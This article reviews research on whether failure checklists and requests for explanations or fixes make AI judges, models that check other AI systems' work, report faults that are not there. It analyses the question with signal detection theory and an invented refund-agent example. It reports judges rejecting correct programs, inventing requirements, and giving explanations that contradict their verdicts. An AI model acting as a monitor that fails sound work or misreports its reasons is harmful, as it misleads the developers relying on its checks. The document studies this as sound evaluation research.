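# Do failure checklists make AI judges report faults that are not there?

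## AI judges, failure checklists and false alarms

An AI judge is a language model that assesses the output of another system. Developers use judges because AI systems produce far more text, code and recorded actions than people have time to read. Some judges score an answer or pick the better of two. Others read one piece of work and report what is wrong with it, often with the help of a failure checklist, which is a written list of the types of failure to look for. A false alarm is a report of a fault that is not there. The open question is whether the checklist causes some of these false alarms, and if so, how.

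### What a judge receives and returns

A judge's prompt usually has four parts: the work, some instructions, a rubric (the written criteria that the judge is to apply) and an output format. An invented case makes this concrete. A customer of an online kitchenware shop writes that her kettle arrived with a cracked lid and that she wants her money back. The shop's AI agent deals with the message, and the judge receives a record of what the agent did:

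1. The agent looks up the order: one kettle, €48, delivered nine days ago.
2. It reads the refund policy. A customer who reports damage within 30 days of delivery gets a full refund and may keep the item.
3. It runs the shop's eligibility check, which authorises a refund of €48.
4. It refunds €48.
5. It replies: "I'm sorry about the lid. I have refunded the full €48, and you can keep the kettle."

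The shop's procedure requires the first three steps before any refund. The judge's instructions are to decide whether the agent handled the request correctly and to report any failure. The rubric is a failure checklist with six items:

- Wrong action: the agent took a step that did nothing for the request.
- Invented detail: it acted on a name, number or date that appears nowhere in the record.
- Skipped check: it acted before completing a check that the procedure requires.
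- Ignored information: it acted against something it had already learned.
- Unfinished task: it stopped before dealing with the request.
- Unsupported promise: its reply asserts something that nothing in the record supports.

The judge returns a verdict (faulty or correct), the name and step of any fault, and a sentence or two of explanation.

The kettle record is a clean item, meaning it contains none of the six failures. A tester can make it faulty by adding a sentence to the reply, such as "A replacement lid is on its way." Nobody ordered a lid, so the promise is unsupported. A fault added on purpose like this is called a seeded fault. A judge working down the list could also report a skipped check in the clean version, because the agent never asked for a photograph of the crack. That would be a false alarm, since the policy does not require one.

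The six items follow the fault types that Mohammadi (2026) used in *trajectory-judge* to test judges on a simulated refund desk. Mohammadi's list had a seventh entry, "none", for a correct run, and the judges returned their reasoning, a yes-or-no verdict, a step number, a fault type and a confidence. Other judges return much less. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the judges at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for teachers. Each one looks for a single failure and gives only a pass or fail with a written reason. The judge in *CocoaBench* (2026), a test of general-purpose AI agents, returns only a string of failure codes and is told to include a code even when it only partly fits. That instruction is reasonable there because the judge sees only runs that have already failed, but it would be risky on a mixture of good and bad runs.

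Developers have good reasons to write such lists. A list makes judgments more consistent because it fixes in advance what counts. If judges are asked only whether the agent did well, one may weigh courtesy and another the amount of the refund. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) includes this property in its definition of a rubric for language models. The criteria are explicit, and separate enough that different evaluators can check each one and reproduce the result. A list also helps judges cover steps that the outcome doesn't reveal. If the agent had refunded the right amount without running the eligibility check, the customer would have noticed nothing, and a judge reading for the outcome might not have noticed either.

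According to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), experts developed MAST, a widely used list of 14 failure modes, by analysing records of multi-agent systems, and an AI judge applies it at scale. Shared names for failures let developers compare systems. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compares three models this way, with MAST figures ranging from 11.8% for disobeying the task specification to 0.8% for withholding information. Small figures are unreliable because a judge that wrongly reports a category 1% of the time could produce a 1% figure from false alarms alone. Changing the judge can also distort comparisons over time. When a vendor upgraded the model behind one MagicSchool judge, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the work under review had not got worse.

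### Hits, false alarms and rare faults

Suppose the kettle shop's agent handles 100,000 requests and gets one in 1,000 wrong. The judge flags 95% of the faulty records and 1% of the clean ones. Its verdicts fall into four groups: faulty records flagged, faulty records missed, clean records flagged and clean records passed.

| | Judge flags the item | Judge passes the item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
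| Faulty item | 95 (hits) | 5 (misses) | 100 |
| Clean item | 999 (false alarms) | 98,901 (correct passes) | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

The hit rate, called recall in machine learning, is the share of faulty items that the judge flags: 95 out of 100. The false alarm rate is the share of clean items that it flags: 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 95 out of 1,094, or about 9%, so about ten of every eleven flags the shop checks will be false alarms.

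The hit rate and the false alarm rate each run along one row of the table. Precision runs down a column and so depends on how many faulty and clean items there are. With p for the share of faulty items, H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate:

precision = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

If one request in ten went wrong, the same judge would have a precision of 91%. If only one in 1,000 did, precision would be 9% even with a perfect hit rate, because almost all the flags would be on requests that had gone right. For half the flags to be correct, the shop would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.1%.

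Test sets tend to understate the effect of false alarms because testers fill them with faults. In Mohammadi's set, 300 of the 400 runs were faulty. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply caught 61% of the faulty runs and flagged 33% of the clean ones, so 85% of the runs it flagged were faulty. Mohammadi calculated that this share would fall to 9% if only 5% of all runs were faulty. A smaller model caught 99% of the faulty runs, but it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. Both were small open models from 2024, so their rates are no guide to current judges. But for any judge that flags some clean runs, the share of correct flags falls as faults become rarer.

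Rohlfs and colleagues checked 4,002 flags that their AI judges had raised on an artificial benchmark, using fixed rules for the common patterns and human review for the rest. They confirmed 24 of the flags, a precision of 0.6%.

### Discrimination and threshold

A judge can raise its hit rate by getting better at telling faulty work from clean work, or by flagging more of everything. Psychologists faced the same ambiguity in hearing and memory tests, and they use signal detection theory to resolve it. In this theory, every item gives the judge some amount of apparent evidence of a fault, and the judge flags items whose evidence exceeds a threshold. Faulty items give more evidence on average, but the amount varies within both groups, so they overlap. For an AI judge, the amount of evidence is a modelling assumption, because nobody measures it directly in the model.

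Discrimination is the distance between the two groups, and its usual measure is d′ ("d-prime"). The measure of the threshold is c. With a fault as the signal:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

The function z converts a percentage into the point on the bell curve below which that percentage of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the judge flags clean and faulty items equally often. A c of 0 means that the judge's threshold is midway between the two groups, a negative c means that it flags readily, and a positive c means that it flags reluctantly. In *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) work through an example in which a hit rate of 93.32% and a false alarm rate of 30.85% give a d′ of 2 and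 a c of −0.5.

For the kettle shop's judge, z(95%) is 1.64 and z(1%) is −2.33, so d′ is about 3.97, which is very high, and c is about 0.34, which is on the cautious side. Ten in eleven of its flags are still wrong, because a threshold that is cautious for a set that is half faulty is far too low for faults this rare.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which is about people checking AI-assisted work, gives the standard rule for setting the threshold. An item is worth flagging when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a faulty item as from a clean one. β is the ratio of clean to faulty items, multiplied by the ratio of what is at stake on a clean item (the difference between a false alarm and a correct pass) to what is at stake on a faulty one (the difference between a miss and a hit). With one fault in 1,000 and equal stakes, β is 999. The kettle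 judge's threshold corresponds to a β of about 4. If the shop could raise it to 999 without changing how well the judge tells faulty items from clean ones, the judge would catch some 60 of the 100 faults and raise about ten false alarms, for a precision of 86%. It would also miss 35 more faults than before. The original threshold would be right only if a miss mattered roughly 250 times as much as a false alarm. These figures depend on the far tails of the bell curve, where a real judge may well behave differently.

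Three cautions apply to published values of d′ and c:

- The sign of c depends on what the researchers treat as the signal. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) treats correct answers as the signal, so there a positive c marks a judge that rejects readily.
- The formulas assume bell curves of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that yes-or-no verdicts cannot test this, and that d′ drifts with the threshold when the assumption fails.
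- A rate of exactly 0% or 100% makes z infinite. Researchers then adjust the counts slightly, commonly by adding half an item to each count and one to each total.

An experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is useful to separate sensitivity (d′) from response bias (c). Five models judged restaurant recommendations, some correct and some with a planted error. The researchers kept the evidence the same but varied how thorough an account of its own checking came with each recommendation. With a detailed account instead of none, false alarms rose from 39% to 60% and accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. The judges still caught the errors but had become more willing to reject correct recommendations, as d′ went from 2.42 to 2.66 while c fell from −0.94 to −1.59. The accuracy score alone would suggest that they had become worse at telling correct recommendations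 from faulty ones. The rise in false alarms is clear, but the evidence that sensitivity held steady is weaker than it looks, because the hit rate was at least 99% throughout and the d′ estimates therefore depend on a handful of misses.

### What it means for a checklist to cause a false alarm

Chen, Zheng and colleagues changed what accompanied the work. Testing the effect of a checklist requires a different comparison, in which the same judge reads the same items with and without the list in its prompt and nothing else changes. The list's effect on false alarms is the false alarm rate with it minus the rate without it, on the same clean items. If the judge reports the missing photograph under both prompts, the list did not cause that false alarm.

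Keeping the judge constant between tests is difficult. When Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge two months later, on a newer version of the model-serving software, its flags on the same 100 clean runs fell from 33 to 23. A researcher who had added a checklist in between could have wrongly attributed the drop to the checklist. Tests with and without the checklist therefore belong in the same session, preferably with each test repeated.

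Adding a checklist also tends to change several things at once. It implies that there are faults to find and supplies names for them, and each extra item adds another chance of a false alarm. The output format that comes with it may also have a field for the fault type but no obvious way to answer that nothing is wrong. Comparing a bare prompt with a full checklist measures the combined effect of these changes, and separating them requires further test conditions.

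Suppose the kettle judge has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% when run without its list on a large set of clean and faulty records. The table gives invented results for three possible effects of adding the list.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the list | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| With the list: better discrimination | 90% | 2% | 3.34 | 0.39 |
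| With the list: lower threshold | 93% | 16% | 2.47 | −0.24 |
| With the list: relabelling | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |

Developers hope that a checklist will improve the judge's discrimination. In that case, the item on unsupported promises leads the judge to compare the reply with the record, so it catches the promised replacement lid and clears the honest reply. This doesn't always happen. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), a checklist hint raised discrimination for one model and lowered it for another.

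With a lower threshold, the judge also catches more seeded faults, so a tester who looked only at hits would prefer this list (93%) to the one that improved discrimination (90%). But the judge also raises more false alarms on the clean records, where it now treats the missing photograph as a skipped check. Rohlfs and colleagues suspect something similar in their own rubrics, where each bullet gave the judge another chance to misread the work and fail it. But they changed the rubrics, the judge models and the number of repeated runs together, so their results cannot isolate the effect of the lists.

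Relabelling changes the name a judge gives a flag without changing what it flags. Without the list, the judge writes that the agent promised a lid nobody had ordered; with it, the judge writes "unsupported promise". The count of unsupported promises rises from zero, although the judge has found nothing new. False alarms can be relabelled too, so a mistaken complaint about the photograph can become a "skipped check" without adding to the total. To detect relabelling, a tester has to score the flag separately from its name. Mohammadi did so for a judge that read every step, which detected 257 of 300 faults and gave 74 of those the wrong type. Chen, Zheng and colleagues recorded whether each rejection of a faulty recommendation named the requirement that the recommendation had broken, and 98% did.

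Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, called the cues that convey an experiment's hypothesis to its participants demand characteristics. Such cues are one way a threshold can move. For an AI judge, the term covers any cue in the prompt that points to an expected answer. It describes how the output shifts with these cues, without assuming that the model wants to please anyone. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of hypnosis, which sometimes improves recall but also increases false memories. Hypnosis may improve memory, or it may lead people to report things they are less sure of. Similarly, a judge that reports more faults when given a checklist may be detecting faults better, or it may have a lower threshold for reporting them. Its hit rate can't show which, because it would rise in either case.

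## What changes when a judge is given the list

Few researchers have tested the same judge with and without a failure checklist. The most direct example comes from *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark for judges that look for cultural errors in text written by language models. These errors can be subtle, as when a story set in Indonesia uses the scent of jasmine as a sign of peace, though many Indonesian readers would think of spirits and funerals.

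### The JuICE experiment

The researchers had three language models write 1,050 responses to everyday requests for stories, ideas and advice, set in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia or Bangladesh. The responses were in English and in each country's main language. Two native speakers and two AI judges independently marked the errors in every response. Each native speaker then checked the errors the other had marked, and both checked those the AI judges had marked. An error entered the benchmark only if everyone who checked it agreed it was an error. This left 7,470 errors, about seven per response.

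The failure checklist in this experiment has seven error types. The researchers call two of them "thin" because they are simple mistakes in language or in facts about a culture. The other five are "thick", meaning a reader has to interpret the text to notice them. They include a wrong tone, real customs combined in an unnatural way, and missing context that a local reader would expect.

The judge was Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. It read each response one line at a time, with the whole response for context, and returned either the faulty passages or an empty list. It worked under five prompting conditions:

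- No taxonomy: the judge looks for any cultural or linguistic errors.
- Definitions: the prompt adds definitions of the seven types.
- Examples: the prompt adds 16 sample paragraphs with their errors marked, two for each type and two with no errors.
- Definitions and examples: the prompt adds both.
- Thin examples only: the prompt adds 14 paragraphs that contain only thin errors, and two with no errors.

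The researchers ran each condition four times with different wordings and averaged the scores. The last two columns convert those scores into approximate counts per 100 validated errors.

| Prompt | Precision | Recall | Hits | Unvalidated flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No taxonomy | 0.598 | 0.340 | 34 | 23 |
| Thin examples only | 0.580 | 0.339 | 34 | 25 |
| Definitions | 0.549 | 0.367 | 37 | 30 |
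| Examples | 0.521 | 0.379 | 38 | 35 |
| Definitions and examples | 0.521 | 0.385 | 39 | 35 |

Without the taxonomy, a recall of 0.340 means the judge found 34 of every 100 validated errors. Those 34 hits were 59.8% of its flags, so it raised 34 / 0.598 = 57 flags, and the other 23 matched no validated error. With definitions and examples, it found 38.5 of every 100 errors, and those hits were 52.1% of its flags, so it raised 38.5 / 0.521 = 74 flags, of which 35 matched no validated error. The counts are approximate because two flags can overlap the same error.

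The full taxonomy added about 17 flags per 100 real errors, and only four or five of those flags were hits. That is 27% of the added flags, compared with 60% of the flags the judge raised without any list.

The prompt with thin examples, a useful control, had as many sample paragraphs and as many error-free ones as the other example prompt, yet it changed almost nothing. The extra flags therefore came from the kinds of error in the examples, and a longer prompt full of marked errors wasn't enough to produce them. Thin examples also reduced recall for four of the five thick error types, although overall recall barely changed.

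JuICE has no set of error-free responses and so gives no false alarm rate, but the rate can be roughly estimated. The benchmark contains about 450 sentences for every 100 validated errors. If every error and every unvalidated flag fell in a separate sentence, about 350 sentences would contain no error. The false alarm rate would then rise from 6.5% without the taxonomy to 10% with the full taxonomy, while discrimination (d′) would fall from 1.10 to 0.98 and the judge's threshold (c) from 0.96 to 0.78. On these figures, the taxonomy made the judge more likely to flag a sentence but no better at telling which sentences contained errors.

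Two stronger judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, followed the same pattern. Averaged over the three prompts with the full taxonomy, precision fell by 4.2 points for Pro and 3.9 for Flash, while recall rose by 4.9 and 5.2 points. Both models flag more readily than Gemma to begin with, so they produce more unvalidated flags. If these changes are applied to their scores on the full benchmark, unvalidated flags per 100 real errors would rise from about 64 to 82 for Pro and from about 92 to 119 for Flash, and each model would catch roughly five more of the real errors. F1, which combines precision and recall, rose by 0.01 for Gemma and fell by 0.01 to 0.02 for the Gemini models. These were single runs, so the shared fall in precision and rise in recall are more reliable than the exact sizes.

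### Are the extra flags really false?

An unvalidated flag may still point to a real error, because the benchmark isn't exhaustive and nobody showed Gemma's flags to the native speakers. Native speakers working alone found just over two errors per response. The total reached seven largely because they accepted 84% to 93% of the errors the AI judges proposed, depending on the judge and the language. They would probably have accepted some of Gemma's extra flags too, but with acceptance rates that high, plausible explanations may have persuaded them to accept errors that weren't real.

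This objection is weaker than it seems. If the same share of unvalidated flags were real errors with and without the taxonomy, precision would be higher in both conditions, but it would still be lower with the taxonomy unless every unvalidated flag was real. For the taxonomy not to lower precision, the extra unvalidated flags would have to be real more often than the original ones. If none of the original 23 were real, nearly half of the 12 or 13 extra ones would have to be.

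Some of the apparent false alarms may be real errors that the benchmark missed. The taxonomy directs the judge towards thick errors, and the benchmark probably misses more of those than of other errors. Thick errors make up 47% of what the native speakers found themselves, but only 39% of what one AI judge found and 24% of what the other found, and the AI judges supplied most of the candidates. The taxonomy therefore probably adds fewer false alarms than the table shows. It could add almost none, but only if the judge was better at finding thick errors than the people who built the benchmark.

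The drop in precision is also modest. Across the four wordings of the prompt without a taxonomy, precision had a standard deviation of 0.05. Adding definitions had an effect of the same size, and the full taxonomy had an effect about one and a half times as large. The gain in recall was statistically significant for only one individual error type, unnatural combinations of customs.

Every prompt told the judge to return an empty list if it found nothing, and the sample paragraphs included clean ones, so the extra flags were not caused by a requirement to find errors. But the prompts with definitions also made the judge assign each error to one of the seven types, while the prompts without them only made it label each error cultural, linguistic or both. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of reading the definitions from the effect of having to use them.

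### Lists that helped, and lists that did not

Another comparison includes clean items, and the list did no harm in it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied written chains of reasoning about moral scenarios, each with a picture. They seeded one of three faults: an omitted step, a contradiction or an invented detail. A generic prompt asked the judge whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. A taxonomy prompt defined the three fault types and asked which, if any, was present. A further prompt also told the judge to check for a missing necessary premise. The values of d′ and c below are calculated from the rates for omissions.

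| Prompt | Clean chains flagged | Omissions found | Contradictions found | Invented details found | d′ (omissions) | c (omissions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Taxonomy | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% | 1.65 | 0.02 |
| Taxonomy plus check for omissions | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% | 1.28 | −0.64 |

Giving the judge the taxonomy raised its hit rate for every fault without changing the rate of false alarms. When told to check for omissions, the judge found a few more of them, but it also flagged half of the clean chains and missed more of the other faults.

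The taxonomy probably succeeded partly because it settled what counted as an error. A chain of reasoning that skips a step contains no false statement or contradiction, so a judge told to look for "a factual or logical error" can reasonably pass it. The taxonomy's definition of an omission made it clear that a skipped step counts as an error. JuICE's definitions leave more to the judge, which still has to decide whether a detail is "jarring" or whether a custom is important enough to mention.

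The test also favoured the taxonomy. Before people checked the chains, GPT-5.2 screened them against the same three definitions. The researchers regenerated clean chains that failed and redid seeded faults that the model could not confirm. Both steps removed cases that a judge with the taxonomy would have misjudged. Even so, the judge given the taxonomy prompt flagged a fifth of the clean chains.

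Security review of code is a harder test, because the lists are longer and the faults are real. In *iCodeReviewer*, Peng, Kim and colleagues (2025) used 345 programs in which a company's developers had found security faults and 337 that they had confirmed to be harmless. One prompt asked for all possible weaknesses. The other listed the 31 weakness types that the company cared about and asked whether any were present. With the list, Qwen 2.5's precision fell from 74% to 62% and its recall from 41% to 31%. For a small version of DeepSeek R1, precision fell from 67% to 55% and recall from 47% to 44%. These scores are weighted averages over weakness types, so they can't be converted into counts of flags as the JuICE scores can.

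Precision and recall both fell, which does not look like the effect of a lower threshold for reporting faults, since that should have raised recall. In the same experiment, however, three engineers rated fewer of the judges' written comments misleading when the judges had the list. The share fell from 76% to 60% for Qwen and from 73% to 65% for DeepSeek. "Misleading" covered both false alarms and wrong assurances that the code was safe, so it is unclear which of the two became rarer.

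Peng and colleagues discuss in detail a program on which the list both helped and harmed Qwen's review. The program had three faults, including an unchecked pointer and memory that it failed to release. Without the list, Qwen identified none of them correctly. With the list, it named those two faults, though it placed one on the wrong line, and it also reported two weaknesses that weren't there. One was command injection, which this program could not have because it issued no system commands. Both false alarms were types on the list. For the same program, DeepSeek reported one wrong weakness without the list and reported nothing with it.

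Checklists look better in tests where every item has a fault. *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024) covers 534 files, each with a security defect that a reviewer had found. Adding ten broad weakness categories to the prompt gave GPT-4 its best overall results and DeepSeek-R1 its best results on Python code. On the 57 files that every model could process, though, DeepSeek-R1 did best with the basic prompt. The study counted an answer as misleading if it reported no defects, but only as uncertain if it reported a different defect from the reviewer's. A judge that flagged more would therefore tend to score better, so the gains could come from telling real defects from sound code more accurately or from reporting defects more readily.

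*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) reports similarly mixed results for judges that score answers or choose between them. Checklists did not always improve the evaluations. The unhelpful items often overlapped with items that people had written, so items written by people are not necessarily useful.

### What a longer list does

Lists also differ in length, and length can matter even if every item is reasonable. Suppose that each item has a small chance a of triggering a false alarm on a clean piece of work, and that any one item is enough to flag it. With k independent items, the chance that none of them fires is (1 − a)^k, so

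false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − a)^k

If ten items each independently flag 2% of clean pieces by mistake, the whole list wrongly flags 1 − 0.98^10, or 18%, of them. To keep the rate for the whole list at 1%, each item could be wrong on only about one clean piece in 1,000. Rohlfs and colleagues suspected that errors added up this way in their rubrics, with each bullet giving the judge another chance to fail good work.

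The assumption that items fire independently is weak, because some clean work looks odd and may trigger several items at once. If every item fired on the same 2% of clean records, the false alarm rate would be 2%, however long the list. A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose that false alarms occur only on an odd-looking 10% of clean records, and that each item fires on 20% of those. Each item would still fire on 2% of clean records overall, but the list could never flag more than 10% of them.

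| Items on the list | Independent items | False alarms only on an odd-looking tenth | All items fire together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 6 | 11% | 7% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% | 2% |
| 14 | 25% | 10% | 2% |
| 31 | 47% | 10% | 2% |

In the middle column, the correlation between any two items is only about 0.18, but it halves the rate for ten items. AI judges do show correlations of about this size. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how far scores on different criteria for the same essay moved together beyond what the essay's quality would explain, which psychologists call a halo effect. The average correlation across 12 judges was 0.26. Essay scores are not rare yes-or-no flags, so this figure is only a rough guide to what to expect from a failure checklist.

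Checklist items also differ in how often they flag clean records. If nine items each flag 0.2% of clean records and a tenth flags 18%, the average is still 2% and the list as a whole still flags about 19%, but the tenth item causes almost all of the false alarms. Real lists seem to be similarly uneven. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026), judges used a long list of error codes. Their average precision was close to zero on many codes, but they did well on both precision and recall for a few concrete ones. The study had no test without the codes, so the results don't show how many of the wrong reports the list caused.

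Some mistakes may come more from an item's wording than from the judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three language models 84 cases that one decision model had judged wrongly with high confidence. The language models repeated the mistake in 218 of 252 verdicts, while the researchers expected about 121. One explanation is that the criterion, read literally, supports an answer that the human raters did not give. An item like that would produce the same false alarm across different judges.

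The effect also depends on what the added items cover. JuICE's seven types subdivided the cultural and linguistic errors that the basic prompt already covered. Its unvalidated flags rose by about half, far less than the number of types would predict. An item that extends the search to something new, such as a rule about photographs of damaged kettles, adds another chance of error.

More detailed instructions can change the kind of mistakes a judge makes even when its accuracy barely changes. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares a basic prompt with two more detailed ones on a task where judges decided whether answers were accurate. Accuracy was 96.6% with the basic prompt and 96.0% with the longest. Between those two prompts, wrong acceptances fell from 330 to 249, or from 81% to 52% of all mistakes, while wrong rejections rose from 76 to 226. The added text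 was not a failure checklist, so this is evidence about detailed instructions in general.

### When one criterion changes the verdict on another

The formula also assumes that adding an item doesn't change the verdicts on the others. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tested this assumption and found it false. The verdict on one criterion shifts with the other criteria the judge assesses alongside it, an effect the researchers call rubric interference.

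In their main test, a judge assessed a response against each criterion in a separate call, and then assessed the same response against all the same criteria in one pass. The researchers also reordered the criteria, compared smaller and larger sets, and added criteria from unrelated conversations. They used four open models (three from the Qwen3 family and Llama 3.1 8B) and three collections of responses. In HealthBench, which contains medical conversations, the judge decides whether a response meets each criterion. The other two, ResearchQA and FLASK, use graded scores.

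On HealthBench, the verdict on a criterion stayed the same in 73% of cases for Llama and 89% for the largest Qwen model. Because a response can have ten criteria, even the largest Qwen model repeated all its verdicts for only 36% of responses. Randomness explains little of this, since each model gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated an evaluation. When irrelevant criteria made up 40% of the list, the middle-sized Qwen model changed about one in ten of its verdicts on the criteria that did apply.

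These results can be used to check the independence assumption by counting changed verdicts instead of false alarms. With eight criteria on HealthBench, the middle-sized Qwen model kept 87.4% of its verdicts. If the changes were independent, it would keep all eight verdicts for 34% of responses (0.874^8), close to the observed 35.5%. On ResearchQA, the same calculation predicts 15%, but the observed figure was 24% because the changes were concentrated in certain responses. The formula can therefore be nearly right on one dataset and clearly too pessimistic on another.

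The researchers measured how often interference changed verdicts and by how much, but didn't report whether it made judges harsher overall. In the one case they describe in full, the middle-sized Qwen model judged a response that filled in a blank about business ethics without citing a source. When the model assessed the criteria together, the comprehension score it gave rose from 3 to 4 out of 5, and the factual support score fell from 3 to 2. A failure checklist could likewise prevent a false alarm on one item while creating one on another.

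A changed verdict is not necessarily worse. The researchers used GPT-4.1 as a reference judge on HealthBench. Two of the four models agreed with it more often when they assessed the criteria together (77% against 73% for the smallest Qwen model), and two agreed slightly more often when they assessed each one alone. GPT-4.1 also makes mistakes, but these figures give no reason to think that joint assessment is generally less accurate. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests judges on responses to prompts with images, found however that GPT-4o did worse on every measure when it assessed all the criteria in one pass, although the prompt told it to keep them separate.

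Part of the mechanism is visible in the model's attention, the weight it gives to earlier text. As the middle-sized Qwen model wrote its assessment of the second criterion, about 17% of its attention went to what it had just written about the first. That average comes from ten samples, and attention is only a partial guide to what determines a verdict. Assessing each criterion in a separate call removes this route, because the judge never sees its other assessments. A longer list still creates more chances for a false alarm, because each item can produce one.

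## The effect of being asked to find faults

Judges given a failure checklist are usually also asked to report what is wrong, and often to explain or repair it. That request may cause false alarms even without a list. JuICE can't show this, because even its prompt without a taxonomy told the judge to look for errors. Jin and Chen (2026) test it more directly in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, where they varied requests for explanations and fixes. They used no list of fault types, so their experiment doesn't test checklists.

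### Asking for an explanation and a fix

Jin and Chen used more than 700 short programming tasks in Python, each with a written requirement, a correct program and a buggy one. The tasks come from three public collections: HumanEval, with 164 tasks; MBPP, which is larger; and QuixBugs, with 40. Five models judged every program without running it. They were GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1. Each model worked under three prompts:

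- Verdict only: the judge answers yes or no to the question of whether the code meets the requirement.
- Verdict and explanation: the judge answers, then briefly explains why the code does or does not meet the requirement.
- Verdict, explanation and fix: the judge answers and, if the answer is no, explains the problem and supplies corrected code.

Jin and Chen treat correct code as the signal, so their "false negatives" are false alarms: correct programs that the models judged faulty. The table gives results for two models on HumanEval, with d′ and c calculated from the counts.

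| Model and prompt | Correct programs rejected (of 164) | Buggy programs accepted (of 164) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 43 (26.2%) | 4 (2.4%) | 2.55 | −0.65 |
| GPT-4o, with explanation | 96 (58.5%) | 0 | 2.53 | −1.48 |
| GPT-4o, with explanation and fix | 120 (73.2%) | 0 | 2.13 | −1.68 |
| Claude, verdict only | 43 (26.2%) | 4 (2.4%) | 2.55 | −0.65 |
| Claude, with explanation | 56 (34.1%) | 2 (1.2%) | 2.57 | −0.88 |
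| Claude, with explanation and fix | 59 (36.0%) | 1 (0.6%) | 2.72 | −1.00 |

On HumanEval, GPT-4o caught four more buggy programs with the longest prompt than with the verdict-only prompt, but it rejected 77 additional correct ones. Its false alarm rate also rose on the other collections, from 36% to 88% on MBPP and from 35% to 60% on QuixBugs. Claude had the same HumanEval counts as GPT-4o with the verdict-only prompt, but with the longest prompt it caught three more buggy programs and rejected only 16 additional correct ones.

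Asking for an explanation did not always increase false alarms. Mistral raised fewer on all three collections when it had to explain its verdict (48% instead of 61% on MBPP, for example). On HumanEval it also accepted about twice as many buggy programs, so its threshold for rejecting a program seems to have risen there. Gemini on HumanEval and QuixBugs, and Claude on MBPP, also raised slightly fewer false alarms. Asking for a fix had a more consistent effect. On every collection, all five models rejected more correct programs with the longest prompt than with the verdict-only prompt, by between 4 and 52 percentage points.

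Some of the smaller increases may be noise. Jin and Chen ran the longest prompt a second time as a baseline for a filter that tests the proposed fixes. In the second run, GPT-4o's false alarm rate on HumanEval hardly changed (70.7%), but Claude's rose from 36% to 46%. Gemini's was lower than its verdict-only rate on all three collections, so there may be no effect on Gemini.

### How far the threshold moved

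Going from the verdict-only prompt to the one with an explanation, GPT-4o's d′ barely changed while its c fell sharply. Since GPT-4o missed no buggy programs with the longer prompt, the values in the table use the usual half-item correction for a hit rate of 100%. For the verdict-only prompt, the corrected hit rate is 160.5 / 165 = 97.3% and the corrected false alarm rate is 43.5 / 165 = 26.4%, so

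d′ = 1.92 − (−0.63) = 2.55

c = −(1.92 − 0.63) / 2 = −0.65

With an explanation, the corrected rates are 99.7% and 58.5%, so

d′ = 2.74 − 0.21 = 2.53

c = −(2.74 + 0.21) / 2 = −1.48

The estimate of d′ depends heavily on the correction. A judge with a true miss rate of 1.8% would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of missing none of 164 buggy programs. If that was GPT-4o's true miss rate with an explanation, its d′ was about 1.9 and its c about −1.2. If the true rate was 0.1%, d′ was about 2.9 and c about −1.7. The threshold fell in both cases, but discrimination may have dropped, stayed the same or improved.

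When the prompt also asks for a fix, GPT-4o's d′ appears to fall to 2.13, but this is hard to interpret because GPT-4o was already catching every buggy program. Lowering its threshold further could not add hits, so any additional false alarms would look like a loss of discrimination. Claude's small rise in d′ is equally uncertain because it depends on three buggy programs.

### The reasons judges gave

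Jin and Chen also sorted the explanations for 4,190 rejections of correct programs by the main reason given. Four reasons cover 87% of them:

- Logic errors (48.2%): the judge claimed that the algorithm was wrong or lacked a step, often without giving an input on which the program would fail.
- Invented requirements (14.1%): the judge rejected the program for breaking a rule that the task did not contain.
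- Boundary errors (13.2%): the judge claimed, for instance, that a comparison should have been "less than or equal to" instead of "less than".
- Misread specifications (11.7%): the judge misunderstood or overlooked part of the requirement.

The judges were claiming that the programs gave wrong results, not simply applying high standards of good practice, since they rarely complained about style, speed or rounding. For all five models, the most common reason was an unsupported claim of a logic error.

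The judges' written reasons may not be what led to their verdicts. GPT-4o sometimes rejected a program and then explained why it was correct. When Jin and Chen had GPT-4o compare verdicts with explanations, it found 61 contradictions in its own answers, and 93% of them were of this kind. In most of Gemini's contradictions, it accepted a program and then described a fault. Contradictions were a small share of GPT-4o's answers, but at least where it rejected a program and then explained why it was correct, the explanation can't have been the reason for the rejection.

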